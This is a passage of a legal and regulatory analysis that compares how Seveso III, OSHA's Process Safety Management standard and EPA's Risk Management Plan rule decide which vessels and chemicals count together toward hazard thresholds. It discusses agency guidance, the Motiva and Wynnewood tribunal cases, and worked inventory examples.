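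*Directive 2012/18/EC* (2015), an earlier draft of the European Commission's answers, has the operator claim that 15 tonnes were in transit. That would have left 5 tonnes, exactly the lower-tier threshold, so the operator would have escaped only the upper-tier duties. In the later version the claim is for 16 tonnes, which would take the warehouse out of the directive altogether. The later version also extends the answer from warehouses to "other places" designed and used for regular storage, so calling the warehouse a depot would not change the answer.

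Marshalling yards are harder to classify. Article 2 names them when it excludes loading, unloading and transfers between means of transport, but a busy yard might also have 20 tonnes of toxic substances in its wagons at any hour. On the group's reasoning, the exclusion would depend on whether the wagons are passing through or the operator regularly uses them as storage.

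## When do US rules treat separate vessels as one process?

A European operator adds up the hazardous inventory of the whole site, while an American operator adds it up separately for each process. Which vessels count as one process depends on the pipework between them and on how far an accident could spread.

OSHA's definition of a process, reprinted in the Federal Register, covers "any activity involving a highly hazardous chemical", including using, storing, making, handling or moving it on site. It counts "any group of vessels which are interconnected" as a single process, as well as separate vessels located "such that a highly hazardous chemical could be involved in a potential release". EPA's definition uses nearly the same words, but with "regulated substance" in place of "highly hazardous chemical". In its guidance, EPA calls the two definitions identical and lists pipes and hoses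 as vessels, along with tanks, drums and barrels.

US rules treat two vessels as one process if a pipe or hose connects them, or if the same release could involve both.

### From "processes" to "a process"

OSHA's proposal of 17 July 1990 did not include the sentence about vessels. It applied to "processes", in the plural, and its definition of the word set no geographic limit. Its clause on flammables used the phrase "onsite in one location" without explaining it. The plural left companies unsure whether to add up quantities across a whole plant. On 1 November 1990 OSHA explained that it "did not intend that facilities aggregate quantities of covered chemicals" and that the relevant quantity was how much "could be released at one point in time". Two weeks later Congress told OSHA and EPA to issue accident-prevention rules and to coordinate them.

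Under the November notice, companies did not have to add up inventories across the whole site, but the notice did not specify how much of the site they had to include. OSHA drew its answer from API 750, a recommended practice from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. API 750 defined a facility as everything that "could reasonably be expected to participate in a catastrophic release" because it was physically connected or close by. It applied where more than five tons of gas or vapour could escape within minutes in a credible failure. OSHA rejected the five-ton test as too complex and set a flat threshold of 10,000 pounds for flammables.

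In the final rule of 24 February 1992, OSHA changed "processes" to "a process" and added the sentence about vessels. It took the ideas of interconnection and proximity from API 750 but left out the phrase "could reasonably be expected". It is harder under OSHA's wording than under the industry's to argue that a particular connected tank would never take part in the accident.

EPA adopted the definition in June 1996 and said in the preamble that it meant to follow OSHA's interpretation. A plant subject to both rules therefore has the same process boundaries under each, except where only one agency grants an exemption.

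The regulatory proposals of 2025 and 2026 would not change the definition of "process". EPA's February 2026 proposal would delete the definition of "natural hazard" and rewrite that of "retail facility", but would keep those of "process" and "stationary source". Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* notes that this leaves chemical transporters with unresolved questions about storage during transport.

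OSHA had been planning a broader revision of the PSM standard. According to Safety+Health's *Trump administration publishes its latest regulatory agenda*, the revision slipped from a proposed rule to the pre-rule stage in the autumn 2024 agenda and is now listed as a long-term action. The law firm Orr & Reno explains that OSHA expects no regulatory action on such items within 12 months.

In January 2024, OSHA replaced its 1994 directive to inspectors with a new one, which AKOSH (2024), Alaska's workplace safety agency, adopted and reprinted. The new directive presents three decades of OSHA's interpretation letters as questions and answers. It is the most detailed account of how OSHA draws the boundary of a process, though it cannot create new duties for employers.

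### Vessels joined by pipes or hoses

In the 2007 Federal Register notice, OSHA explained that for separate vessels, it must show that a release from one could contribute to a release from the other. It need not show this for connected vessels, because the standard presumes that every part of a physically connected process can take part in a catastrophic release.

OSHA based this partly on grammar. The words about a potential release come directly after "separate vessels", so OSHA applies them only to those. It also relied on the word "or" between the two kinds of vessel, even though its own definition, quoted in the same notice, has "and" there, and "or" is EPA's wording. The text is less decisive than OSHA made it sound, but OSHA's reading is still the more natural one, and comments from the time support it. AT&T, for instance, had suggested measuring the largest amount "in a process (or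 connected processes)".

The physical argument for treating connected tanks as one process is that both can empty through one hole. Companies have asked whether closing the connection is enough to separate them. In a letter to Union Carbide, OSHA (1995) addressed a double block and bleed, which consists of two closed valves with an open vent between them, so that anything leaking past the first valve escapes before it can reach the second. Union Carbide pointed out that under OSHA's own rule on isolating equipment, a block is an "energy isolating device". OSHA still considered the vessels interconnected, because it assumed a reasonable probability that an event such as an explosion would affect both despite the valves and operating procedures.

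OSHA takes the same view of isolation valves and excess flow valves, which are meant to limit a leak. OSHA only hints at another good reason for this when it describes such controls as "required by the PSM standard". The standard obliges the employer to test the valve and train the people who close it. If the valve exempted a tank from the standard, those duties could disappear too, and the valve might then stop working without anyone noticing.

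Vessels connected by a pipe count as one process even if the pipe is underground. In the directive adopted by AKOSH, OSHA describes a plant that fills propane bottles for barbecues. An isolated tank farm holds more than 10,000 pounds of gas, and an underground pipe carries it to the filling building. Although the plant observes the separation distances in the fire code, OSHA treats the tank farm and the filling operation as one process. The finished bottles are in a third building with no pipe to it, so they have to be assessed separately. Each bottle holds just under 20 pounds, so a little over 500 would reach the 10,000-pound threshold on their own.

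Two vessels are interconnected while a temporary hose joins them. OSHA also includes a tank that is "only occasionally connected by hoses", which is consistent because the threshold applies at any single point in time. If workers attach the hose once a month and the two tanks together hold a threshold quantity at that moment, OSHA expects the whole safety programme to be in place. An employer who wants to stay outside the standard must be able to show that their combined contents never reach the threshold.

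A railcar holding more than a threshold quantity is a process by itself when a company parks it on its private track and uses it to feed equipment. All the connected equipment that contains the chemical becomes part of that process, even if it could never hold a threshold quantity itself. Although a broken hose could release just as much from a tank truck, neither OSHA nor EPA counts the truck's contents while its tractor is attached, because transport regulators have jurisdiction over them.

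The presumption about connected vessels looks weakest in OSHA's example of two processes under one roof. Process A holds more than the threshold quantity of flammable liquid and sends a metered flow through a narrow pipe to process B, which holds less than the threshold. Distance and fire walls separate them, and nobody expects a release in one to cause a release in the other. OSHA still covers process B because the pipe connects it to process A.

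OSHA gave a similar answer in 2017 about two hydrogen plants with controls to stop the gas from flowing backwards. SAFTENG's *OSHA Interpretation on Connected Processes managed by two different companies*, a commentary for process safety practitioners, called this a major departure from past practice. It asked whether a laboratory becomes part of the process if a quarter-inch pipe takes less than five pounds of a chemical to it. On that view, nearly everything in a chemical plant would be part of the process, since nearly everything is connected.

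The complaint about overreach is fair, but the policy was not new. OSHA had already refused in the 1995 letter to accept valves as a boundary. Inspectors may have been more lenient in practice.

But OSHA has moved towards the critics on equipment that does not contain the chemical. Union Carbide had also asked about a polymer plant in two parts, linked only by a line that blew plastic pellets from one to the other. The first part held flammables above the threshold, while the second held none and was far enough away that a fire or explosion was unlikely to affect it. In its 1995 letter, OSHA called the whole plant a single process, although it added that the duties for covered processes vary from one process to another. In the 2024 directive, OSHA describes almost the same plant but puts the second part outside the covered process, citing the 1995 letter in support.

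The new answer makes more sense, because pellets can't carry enough solvent from one building to another to fuel a fire. But it doesn't clearly settle the laboratory case. In one answer, OSHA excludes downstream equipment that cannot cause a release or hinder the response to one, provided it contains less than a threshold quantity. In the polymer answer, the equipment must contain none of the chemical. Equipment holding five pounds would therefore meet the quantity limit in the first answer but not the one in the polymer answer.

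Connected equipment that contains none of the hazardous chemical can also be part of a covered process. OSHA's example is a system that supplies nitrogen to the space above the liquid in two flammable-liquid tanks. If the nitrogen fails, an explosive mixture of vapour and air could form. The nitrogen doesn't count toward the threshold quantity, but the employer has to maintain the system under the PSM standard. EPA treats cooling water, steam and electricity the same way.

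OSHA does not count flammable liquids stored in unpressurised tanks and kept below their boiling point without refrigeration, even if a pipe connects the tank to a covered process. The exemption ends if the company uses the tank for something other than storage or transfer, such as mixing, so using a motor-driven agitator can add the tank's entire contents to the process total.

### Vessels that nothing connects

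If no pipe or hose connects the vessels, the operator has to consider whether one accident could involve more than one of them. EPA asks whether a release from one container could cause a release from another, and whether an outside event, such as the collapse of a storage rack, could open several at once. The scenario has to be credible, but it doesn't have to be frequent. OSHA likewise considers the likelihood of a release irrelevant to whether its standard applies, but the chance that one event would affect both vessels is part of the test for co-location.

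In OSHA's standard example, two unconnected pressurised propane tanks hold 8,000 pounds each. Each stands inside a dike, a low containment wall, that could hold the tank's full contents, and the two dikes share a wall. OSHA adds the tanks together, which gives 16,000 pounds against a threshold of 10,000, because a leak from one would probably form a vapour cloud that could ignite and damage the other. The dike would hold liquid propane but not the cloud.

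OSHA then replaces the propane with ammonia and changes nothing else. The ammonia threshold is also 10,000 pounds, but the plant no longer has a covered process because OSHA sees "no reasonable condition" in which a release from one tank could cause a release from the other.

That answer is hard to accept as a general rule for toxic chemicals, because it covers only the risk that one tank could set off the other and leaves out anything else that could damage both. EPA tells operators to assume that a fire or explosion from another source could happen, and warns that it may well release toxic substances from several vessels. Under EPA's guidance, the same two ammonia tanks could count together if they stood next to a large flammable store.

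OSHA itself considers outside fires in another example. A company uses hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas with a threshold of 1,000 pounds, to treat plastic bottles. It keeps 24 cylinders of 80 pounds each in an open warehouse, on two racks at least 120 feet apart. Each rack holds 960 pounds, just below the threshold, and together they hold 1,920. OSHA counts them as one process because a fire could engulf the building and the cylinders are not designed to withstand one. The ammonia answer would be consistent with this one if the ammonia tanks stood in the open with nothing flammable nearby, but OSHA does not state that condition.

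Neither OSHA nor EPA sets a distance at which vessels count as separate. OSHA has no standard method for working one out and tells employers to consider the chemicals, quantities, process conditions and site layout. EPA's *Process identification and distance between vessels* tells operators to ask how much could escape "if the worst happens", including in a natural disaster.

The operator is the first to judge whether separate vessels count as one process. According to EPA's *What is the definition of "process"?*, this judgement must be reasonable, and the operator should document it. An employer doesn't have to register a covered process with OSHA, and an operator who concludes that no process reaches EPA's threshold doesn't have to submit a risk management plan. A mistaken conclusion might therefore go unnoticed until an inspection or an accident.

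The test also applies to small containers. OSHA considers a warehouse that stores shaving cream, hair spray and similar products in cans of up to 33 ounces, with butane, isobutane or propane as the propellant. Because the cans are close enough together that a fire in one could spread to the next, OSHA counts the propellant in all of them. If each can contained 4 ounces of propellant, 40,000 cans would reach the 10,000-pound threshold. The warehouse complies with the fire code for aerosols, but that affects only how the employer meets the PSM duties, not whether they apply.

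This strict result is hard to reconcile with OSHA's reason for exempting shops. OSHA wrote in 1992 that retail facilities keep chemicals in small packages, "making a large release unlikely", but the warehouse holds the same cans. Perhaps shops are exempt because they hold fewer cans, though the threshold alone would then exclude most shops.

Vessels holding other regulated substances above their thresholds can also link two distant vessels into one larger process. In EPA's example, the two distant vessels hold the same substance, each in an amount slightly below the threshold.

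Suppose two outer tanks each hold 90 percent of the threshold quantity of a toxic gas, and a tank of flammable gas stands halfway between them. If an explosion of the middle tank could burst both outer tanks, one accident could release 1.8 times the threshold, so it makes sense to add the two toxic quantities together. The flammable gas does not count toward that total.

A long row of tanks is harder to classify. Each tank might be close enough to damage its neighbours, while no plausible accident at one end would directly reach the other. Grouping each tank with its neighbours would make the whole row one process. Under EPA's basic test, which is whether the same accident could affect the vessels, the two ends would be separate unless a fire could travel along the row. EPA wrote only that the distant vessels "may be considered" part of the larger process, which leaves the operator to decide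 which of these situations applies.

Co-location can matter even when every vessel is over its own threshold. EPA's *Applicability of program levels and prevention program requirements for co-located vessels* covers a tank of a million pounds of toluene diisocyanate, a toxic liquid. By itself, the tank would be in the second of EPA's three programme levels and outside the PSM standard. But it stands near chlorine equipment that is subject to the PSM standard and EPA's third level. If one event could release both chemicals, the PSM standard and the third level apply to the tank too.

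### Why a wall can separate vessels when a valve cannot

EPA and OSHA seem to disagree about whether walls can divide vessels into separate processes. EPA lets an operator count vessels separately if fire walls or barricades between them would contain a blast. OSHA repeatedly states that employers cannot use "engineering and administrative controls" to draw the boundary of a process, and a blast wall is an engineering control.

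The conflict is mostly about vocabulary. In the directive reprinted by AKOSH, OSHA uses "engineering controls" for equipment that must physically operate to be effective, such as shutdown systems, sprinklers and self-closing fire doors. "Passive safeguards" work without any action or intervention, and include distance, blast-resistant construction, drainage and dikes. OSHA accepts well-designed, reliable passive safeguards as a boundary, but only between vessels that are not interconnected.

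EPA's guidance also mentions walls only when it discusses unconnected vessels. For connected vessels, it assumes that shutoff valves fail. Both agencies would therefore treat two unconnected tanks as separate processes if a good wall stood between them, but would ignore the wall if a pipe ran through it to connect them. This is why the fire walls between processes A and B did not separate them.

The wall must also suit the accident. For the hydrogen fluoride racks, OSHA was asked about concrete block walls at least eight feet high. It replied that an effective wall would have to provide complete separation, for example by reaching the ceiling, and have a suitable fire rating. With such a wall, each rack's 960 pounds could count separately. The company would also have to keep the racks apart from the area where it treats the bottles, because that area holds at least 160 pounds and would bring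 the total with one rack to at least 1,120. It is doubtful whether a fire wall with a self-closing door would qualify, since the separation would depend on a device that OSHA does not accept.

It is reasonable to disregard a wall between two full tanks when a wide pipe runs through it. This is harder to justify for the metered flow to process B, where OSHA concedes that neither side is expected to affect the other. The presumption spares OSHA from having to prove how an explosion would travel through each plant's pipework, but it also means the rule covers some connections that add little to the severity of the worst accident.

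### Whose vessels count

Because pipes can cross property lines, both agencies also need a limit on how far a process extends. OSHA takes its limit from the phrase "on site in one location", which it interpreted in 2007 after the tribunal in the *Motiva* case asked what it meant. The vessels must be within contiguous areas controlled by one employer or a group of affiliated employers. If a plant reaches the threshold only by counting what is in a truck or pipeline outside its perimeter, the standard does not apply. The phrase appears only in the clause on flammables, but OSHA reads the same limit into the rule for listed toxic chemicals.

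Under EPA's rule, a process cannot extend beyond the stationary source. The Federal Register notice describes the OSHA and EPA boundaries as "similar", but they differ in details. OSHA takes "contiguous" to mean touching or nearby. EPA takes it to mean adjoining, though plots on either side of a public road or railway still count. EPA does not treat two plants as contiguous if their only link is a pipeline along a right-of-way.

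Unlike OSHA, EPA also requires the operations to belong to the same industrial group. If a company runs a petrochemical plant next to its own refinery, EPA normally treats them as two stationary sources with two risk management plans. It treats them as one if the chemical plant uses most of the refinery's output. OSHA would look at the shared site and common ownership, and could treat connected vessels in the two plants as a single process.

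The 2017 hydrogen letter addressed the rule on affiliated employers. One company generated hydrogen and piped it to its neighbour, and the gas changed ownership at the fence. The supplier also kept a reserve at a separate spot on the customer's property. The hydrogen reached the 10,000-pound threshold only if the amounts in the generator, the reserve, the pipe and the customer's stock were added together.

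OSHA added them all together. In its published answer, it did not accept the backflow controls or the fire-code distances around the reserve supply as boundaries. It said both employers were responsible for complying but could divide the work by contract.

The answer depends on how the companies were related, which the two accounts of the case describe differently. OSHA calls them affiliated employers but does not explain what made them affiliated. SAFTENG describes them as different businesses, a customer and an industrial gas supplier that builds its plants next to large customers. If common ownership made them affiliated, the answer only stops a corporate group from dividing a process among its members. If a long-term supply contract and a shared site were enough, many independent companies that exchange chemicals with their neighbors would have to add their stocks together.

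## How have US tribunals decided where a process ends?

OSHA's letters and directives give only OSHA's view of where a process ends, and an employer that disagrees can contest a citation. An administrative law judge hears the case first. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), a tribunal independent of OSHA, can review the judge's decision, and the losing side can then appeal to a federal court. The two leading disputes concern a propane terminal in Delaware and a steam boiler in Oklahoma.

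### A propane terminal behind a fence

In November 2002, OSHA cited Motiva Enterprises for breaches of the PSM standard at Delaware City and proposed a penalty of $2,500. OSHRC's 2006 decision, *Secretary of Labor v. Motiva Enterprises, LLC*, describes a propane refinery with seven storage tanks on one side of a cyclone fence and a distribution terminal on the other, run by two Motiva divisions. Each tank could hold 100,000 pounds of propane and normally held more than the 10,000-pound threshold. Pipes carried the propane over the fence to the terminal, where customers' drivers used a hose to fill their tanker trucks. About 39,000 pounds could flow into a truck in half an hour, but the pipes could hold less than 10,000 pounds in total.

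Motiva accepted that the standard applied to the refinery and disputed only whether it applied to the terminal. The two sides submitted an agreed statement of facts instead of calling witnesses.

The judge ruled for OSHA in 2003. He treated storing the propane, piping it and loading it as one activity. Motiva had conceded that the terminal met the first sentence of the definition, on "any activity involving a highly hazardous chemical", and the judge thought the second sentence, on vessels, did not narrow the first. He found the threshold quantity in the tanks and also in the trucks.

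OSHRC reversed the judge in September 2006. It agreed that the tanks held the threshold quantity, but it did not count the trucks, because both sides had accepted that the workplace safety statute did not govern them. OSHA lost on the wording of the clause on flammables, which applies to a process with 10,000 pounds "on site in one location". OSHA argued that the terminal satisfied this phrase simply because pipes made it part of the same process as the tanks. OSHRC objected that the phrase would then mean nothing, even though the drafters had included it in the clause on flammables and left it out of the one on listed chemicals.

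OSHRC left it to OSHA, as the policymaker, to supply a meaning, and said it would review any later interpretation under "standard deference principles". It also noted that the agreed facts did not establish how far the tanks were from the terminal, or whether an accident at one could involve the other. OSHRC wrote that such evidence "might have assisted" it.

McDermott Will & Emery, the law firm that represented Motiva, reported that OSHRC had agreed that a pipe alone is not enough for flammables, and that "there must be evidence" that an accident on one side could affect the other. The first claim is fair, since OSHA relied on the pipe alone and lost. The second overstates the decision, because such evidence might have helped OSHA, but OSHRC did not say that OSHA must always produce it. The firm suggested that an employer might keep a facility with less than 10,000 pounds outside the standard,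 even with a pipe to a covered one, if it ensured that an event in one could not affect the other. OSHA rejected that reading within nine months.

### OSHA's answer to the five words

In a June 2007 Federal Register notice, OSHA interpreted "on site in one location" to mean within contiguous property that one employer or its affiliates control. Motiva would have lost under this interpretation, because one company controlled both sides of the fence and pipes crossed it.

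OSHA had to answer the objection that every word in a regulation should have some effect. It replied that "site" and "location" are almost synonyms, so the drafters could not have been trying very hard to avoid repetition. It also argued that reading more into the phrase "on site in one location" would cancel the most important change in the final 1992 rule, the sentence on interconnected and co-located vessels. Finally, it said the phrase does have an effect, which is to exclude trucks and pipelines outside the plant's perimeter from the count.

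The argument about the 1992 change is good. If OSHA had to show that two connected propane tanks could affect each other, connected vessels would face the same test as separate ones, and the word "interconnected" would add nothing for flammables. The argument about the perimeter has a weakness. OSHA wanted the same limit for toxic chemicals, whose clause lacks the phrase, so it said the limit was also "implicit" in the definition of a process. But if the definition already contains the limit, the phrase is redundant.

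OSHA also overstated OSHRC's opposing position. It wrote in the notice that OSHRC had suggested the phrase has a meaning "wholly apart" from the definition of a process, but OSHRC had written that the words must have "some meaning apart" from it.

The drafting history explains the redundancy better than the grammar does. OSHA wrote the phrase when nothing else in the text set a geographic limit, and kept it when adding the sentence on vessels. OSHA's reading is therefore reasonable, though not the only possible one.

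### A boiler full of water

On 28 September 2012, workers at the Wynnewood refinery in Oklahoma were starting up a steam boiler during a maintenance shutdown when too much natural gas entered its firebox and the boiler exploded. One worker died at once and another 28 days later. In *Secretary of Labor v. Wynnewood Refining Co., LLC* (March 2019), OSHRC upheld eleven PSM violations concerning the boiler and one other, with penalties totaling $58,000.

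The boiler held water, and on appeal neither side claimed that it contained a highly hazardous chemical. It stood about 100 feet from the reactor column of the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The company had told EPA that this unit stored or processed 50,000 pounds of flammable liquid and that the alkylation unit stored or processed 100,000 pounds. In normal operation, a 4.1-mile pipeline network carried by-product gas from these units for use in the boiler's fuel, and a shared main carried steam from the boiler to the units.

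The sentence on vessels includes the condition "such that a highly hazardous chemical could be involved in a potential release". The company first argued that this condition applied to interconnected vessels as well as separate ones, because no commas limited it to separate vessels. OSHA would then have had to prove that the boiler could cause or contribute to a release.

OSHRC disagreed, reasoning that "which are interconnected" makes sense by itself while "which are located" needs the ending to complete it, so the ending applies only to separate vessels. The chairman, Heather MacDougall, thought the sentence was too badly drafted to have a plain meaning, but she accepted OSHA's reading because it was reasonable and OSHA had been consistent.

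The company also argued that the fuel and steam lines linked the boiler to the two units only indirectly. OSHRC used a dictionary to decide that "interconnected" includes indirect links, whereas "connect" describes a direct one. The distinction is unconvincing, because the entry it quoted for "connect" refers to joining things, usually through something in between. OSHRC didn't need the distinction, since people ordinarily describe everything on a network of pipes as connected. But that usage sets no obvious limit on what counts as connected, because the steam main linked the boiler to virtually every process in the refinery.

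OSHRC's second, independent reason was the boiler's location. The blast threw a ladder and a platform forty feet into an operators' shelter. The company pointed out that no process equipment had been damaged, and argued that OSHA had to show a catastrophic release was probable. OSHRC held that the standard requires only that a chemical "could" be involved. OSHA's expert testified that the explosion would have been worse if the boiler had been making steam, and the company's own expert was surprised that the fuel lines had not caught fire. The location is a stronger reason than the steam main because it depends on what an explosion could do to the cracking unit.

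### The appeal and its critics

In October 2020, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit upheld the violations by two votes to one in *Scalia v. Wynnewood Refining Co., LLC*. The majority found the phrase "any activity involving" broad enough to include a vessel that contains none of the hazardous chemical. It agreed with OSHRC about the grammar, so OSHA had to prove only that the boiler was interconnected with a covered process.

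The court did not decide whether an indirect connection is enough. The company first raised that point in its reply brief, which was too late, so the judges let OSHRC's finding stand. They also did not need to rule on the boiler's location or on deference to OSHA. *Tenth Circuit Upholds OSHA Interpretations on Scope of PSM Standard*, a commentary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, therefore treats it as unsettled whether a process extends through a long chain of pipes and equipment to a unit that seems to pose no risk of a release.

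Judge Robert Bacharach, dissenting in the Tenth Circuit, read the first sentence of the definition as covering activities, which can include equipment that holds no hazardous chemical. He read the second as a rule for adding quantities, which therefore covers only vessels that contain such a chemical. In the 1992 preamble, OSHA had explained the second sentence as applying to vessels "containing a highly hazardous chemical", whose quantities "would be aggregated". The OSHA representative who decided that the standard applied to the boiler had also testified that a vessel would need to contain such a chemical. Because OSHRC had relied only on the second sentence, Bacharach would have thrown out all eleven boiler violations.

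The dissent gives a more persuasive account than the majority opinion of why OSHA wrote the second sentence. The majority refused to consider the preamble because it found the text clear, and it used the first sentence to support a finding that OSHRC had made under the second. But Bacharach accepted that the boiler would fall under the standard if OSHA showed that the refinery used it in a covered activity. OSHRC had reasoned that way in *Delek* (2015), a case about a unit that kept hazardous vapours out of a refinery control room, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the relevant part of that decision.

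While the appeal was pending, an article on the legal commentary website JD Supra called the OSHRC ruling a "dramatic expansion" of the standard. It warned that employers would have to bring more equipment into their maintenance programmes, training, written procedures and hazard analyses, and that EPA could apply the same reasoning to its own rule. The article relied on a letter in which OSHA (1997) let employers leave out harmless downstream equipment that holds less than a threshold quantity.

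OSHRC's reasoning conflicts with that letter because it made the physical connection sufficient, but the result probably doesn't, since OSHRC also found that a boiler explosion could involve the chemicals nearby. Richard Fairfax, a former OSHA enforcement director, argued in Safety+Health's *Process safety management* that the case only confirmed how OSHA had always enforced the standard. He added that the refinery used the boiler's steam for safety tasks such as purging process vessels. OSHA (1995) had already told Union Carbide in a letter of 14 September 1995 that utilities are part of a process where they can affect a release. OSHA kept the exception from the 1997 letter in its 2024 directive, so the feared expansion has not appeared in its guidance.

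### Adding quantities and extending duties

Both cases were about how far the duties extend once a process is over the threshold. In *Motiva*, each tank normally held more than 10,000 pounds. In *Wynnewood*, the two units held five and ten times the threshold, and the boiler added nothing to the total. Neither tribunal had to decide whether an employer must add together stocks that are each below the threshold, so the decisions give only indirect guidance to operators who split an inventory.

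OSHA uses one definition to decide both which equipment belongs to a process and which quantities to add together, so the two questions are easy to confuse. The ruling on the definition's grammar should apply to adding as well. If OSHA does not have to prove a risk of release to include a connected boiler in a process, it does not have to prove one to add up two connected tanks of 6,000 pounds each.

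The ruling on vessels without chemicals is harder to apply to other cases. Suppose the two 6,000-pound propane tanks stand far apart with no propane line between them, and one boiler heats both through steam pipes. Under OSHRC's reasoning, the boiler and tanks could form one interconnected group holding 12,000 pounds, even though a single accident is unlikely to involve both tanks. Under Bacharach's reading, the boiler would not link the tanks, and neither would reach the threshold. This is an inference from the opinions, and OSHA might not take this position, since its 2024 directive excludes some connected equipment that holds none of the chemical.

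Bacharach's reading is more sensible for adding up quantities. But it makes sense for the duties to cover the boiler, because its failure could cause an accident in a process that is already over the threshold.

Including equipment in a process also does not necessarily mean that every part requires the same work. In its letter on the polymer plant, OSHA (1995) explained that the maintenance provisions are meant to keep hazardous chemicals contained. An employer's duty can hardly be the same for a conveyor that carries only pellets as for equipment that holds those chemicals.

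### Later cases and deference to agencies

Little case law on the definition seems to have followed. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, OSHRC does not treat a judge's decision as precedent unless it has reviewed the decision itself, and it has often lacked the quorum to act. A dispute about a pipe can therefore end in a ruling that binds only the parties, which may help explain why there is so little case law.

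The Supreme Court has reduced the weight judges give to agencies' interpretations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), it held that judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after they have tried every ordinary method of interpretation, and the agency's reading is reasonable, official and based on its expertise. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

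The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Multistar Industries, Inc* (2024), a non-precedential decision about EPA's rule, shows how these cases work together. Multistar stored railcars of trimethylamine, a regulated substance, on its private tracks and claimed an exemption for storage incidental to transport. The court held that cars standing for more than a month were plainly not in transport. It found the rule ambiguous for shorter stays and accepted EPA's view, published in a 1998 preamble, that a container is in transport only while attached to the vehicle that delivered it. In interpreting a similar exemption in a separate statute, the court considered the government's past practice but did not defer to it. It upheld an $850,000 penalty.

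OSHA's 2007 notice interprets a regulation, so *Kisor* is the more direct test. At least in the Tenth Circuit, the notice's reading of interconnected vessels no longer needs deference, because the court reached the same result from the regulation's text. Its reading of "on site in one location" is more open to challenge. *Wynnewood* did not test that reading, as the boiler and both units there were inside one refinery.

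An employer could argue that OSHA adopted that reading fifteen years after the rule, in response to losing a case, and that it leaves the phrase with almost no effect. In OSHA's favor, the agency published the notice as its official position after OSHRC had invited one, and explained it at length. The phrase is also ambiguous enough that three commissioners could not determine how it applied to a fence and some pipes. The reading would probably survive a challenge, though this is less certain than it was in 2007.

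OSHA could settle where a process ends by rewriting the definition. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, reported that "Defining the limits of a PSM-covered process" was among the changes OSHA was considering in 2022. That revision is now a long-term item on the regulatory agenda, so tribunals must still apply the 1992 wording.

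## Would the same inventory be covered under all three sets of rules?

An American operator that knows which vessels form one process must still work out which of the chemicals in them to add together. OSHA and EPA define a process the same way but have different rules for adding chemicals, so the same tanks can be covered by OSHA's PSM standard but not by EPA's RMP rule.

### Which substances each agency adds

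In a letter to a gas supplier, OSHA (1994) explained that it adds different flammable liquids together and different flammable gases together, but does not combine the two totals. The standard therefore does not cover a process with 9,000 pounds of flammable gas and 9,000 pounds of flammable liquid, although it would cover one with 10,000 pounds of either. OSHA never adds different toxic or reactive chemicals together, even if they are side by side.

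EPA doesn't add different flammables together, because its *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994) gives each of 63 named flammable substances its own threshold of 10,000 pounds. OSHA instead set one threshold for flammable gas or liquid as a class. EPA's list is also narrower, including only gases and very volatile liquids, which have a flash point below 73°F and boil below 100°F, while OSHA includes any liquid with a flash point below 100°F.

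Some chemicals on OSHA's toxic and reactive list are also flammable, and OSHA applies whichever threshold is lower. Methyl chloride has a threshold of 15,000 pounds on that list, but it is a flammable gas, so the 10,000-pound threshold applies. If a process held 6,000 pounds of methyl chloride and 6,000 pounds of propane, OSHA would presumably count 12,000 pounds of flammable gas.

OSHA comes closest to adding toxic chemicals together in its entry for mixtures of chloropicrin and methyl bromide, two fumigants. The mixture has a threshold of 1,500 pounds. A 1,500-pound batch with 30 percent chloropicrin contains 450 pounds of chloropicrin and 1,050 pounds of methyl bromide. Both amounts are below the separate thresholds of 500 pounds for chloropicrin and 2,500 pounds for methyl bromide, but the batch reaches the threshold for the mixture.

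### Three small inventories

The OSHA thresholds below come from its *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* and its clause on flammables. The EPA thresholds come from its *List of Regulated Substances under the Risk Management Plan (RMP) Program*, except the ammonia figure, which comes from forsyth.cc's *112r toxic list*. The European Union thresholds come from its Annex I. Ten thousand pounds is 4.54 tonnes.

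| Substance | OSHA | EPA | Seveso, lower and upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propane and butane, liquefied | 4.54 t for all flammable gases together | 4.54 t for each | 50 and 200 t together |
| Flammable liquids | 4.54 t together | 4.54 t for each listed liquid | From 10 and 50 t to 5,000 and 50,000 t |
| Chlorine | 0.68 t (1,500 lb) | 1.13 t (2,500 lb) | 10 and 25 t |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 4.54 t (10,000 lb) | 4.54 t (10,000 lb) | 50 and 200 t |

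EPA first proposed lower thresholds than OSHA's for 15 chemicals. Commenters objected that workers generally face a more immediate threat from a release than the public does. EPA kept its own method, which ranks chemicals by toxicity and volatility, but widened the range of thresholds. In the final list, only methyl chloride had a lower threshold than OSHA's.

The next table shows how these thresholds apply to three inventories, and to a variant of the first in which the operator blends the gases. The results hold if the vessels in each inventory form one process, nobody uses or sells the gases as fuel, and the liquids are in reactors rather than exempt storage tanks.

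| Inventory | Total | Does the OSHA standard apply? | Does the EPA rule apply? | Seveso lower-tier sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 lb of propane and 6,000 lb of butane in connected vessels | 5.44 t | Yes: 12,000 lb against 10,000 | No: 6,000 lb of each against 10,000 | 0.11 |
| The same gases, blended | 5.44 t | Yes: 12,000 lb against 10,000 | Yes: 12,000 lb against 10,000 | 0.11 |
| Three vessels, each with 5,000 lb of a different flammable liquid | 6.80 t | Yes: 15,000 lb against 10,000 | No: 5,000 lb of each against 10,000 | 0.001 to 0.68 |
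| 1,400 lb of chlorine beside 9,000 lb of anhydrous ammonia | 4.72 t | No: each is below its threshold | No: each is below its threshold | 0.15 |

None of these inventories reaches the Seveso lower tier. The range for the liquids is wide because the directive's threshold depends on how flammable they are and, as with o-xylene, on how the operator keeps them.

The chlorine and ammonia are outside all three sets of rules, but for different reasons. The directive adds them together and has high thresholds: 0.64/10 + 4.08/50 = 0.15. The American thresholds are much lower, but neither agency adds the two gases together. A Seveso-style sum with American thresholds would give:

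OSHA: 1,400/1,500 + 9,000/10,000 = 0.93 + 0.90 = 1.83

EPA: 1,400/2,500 + 9,000/10,000 = 0.56 + 0.90 = 1.46

Either total would be enough to trigger duties. In one respect, such a sum would make more sense in the United States than in Europe, because it would combine chemicals at the same site only where one accident could involve them all. EPA's thresholds also suit it reasonably well, since chemicals with similar toxicity and volatility scores have the same threshold.

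### When the whole mixture counts

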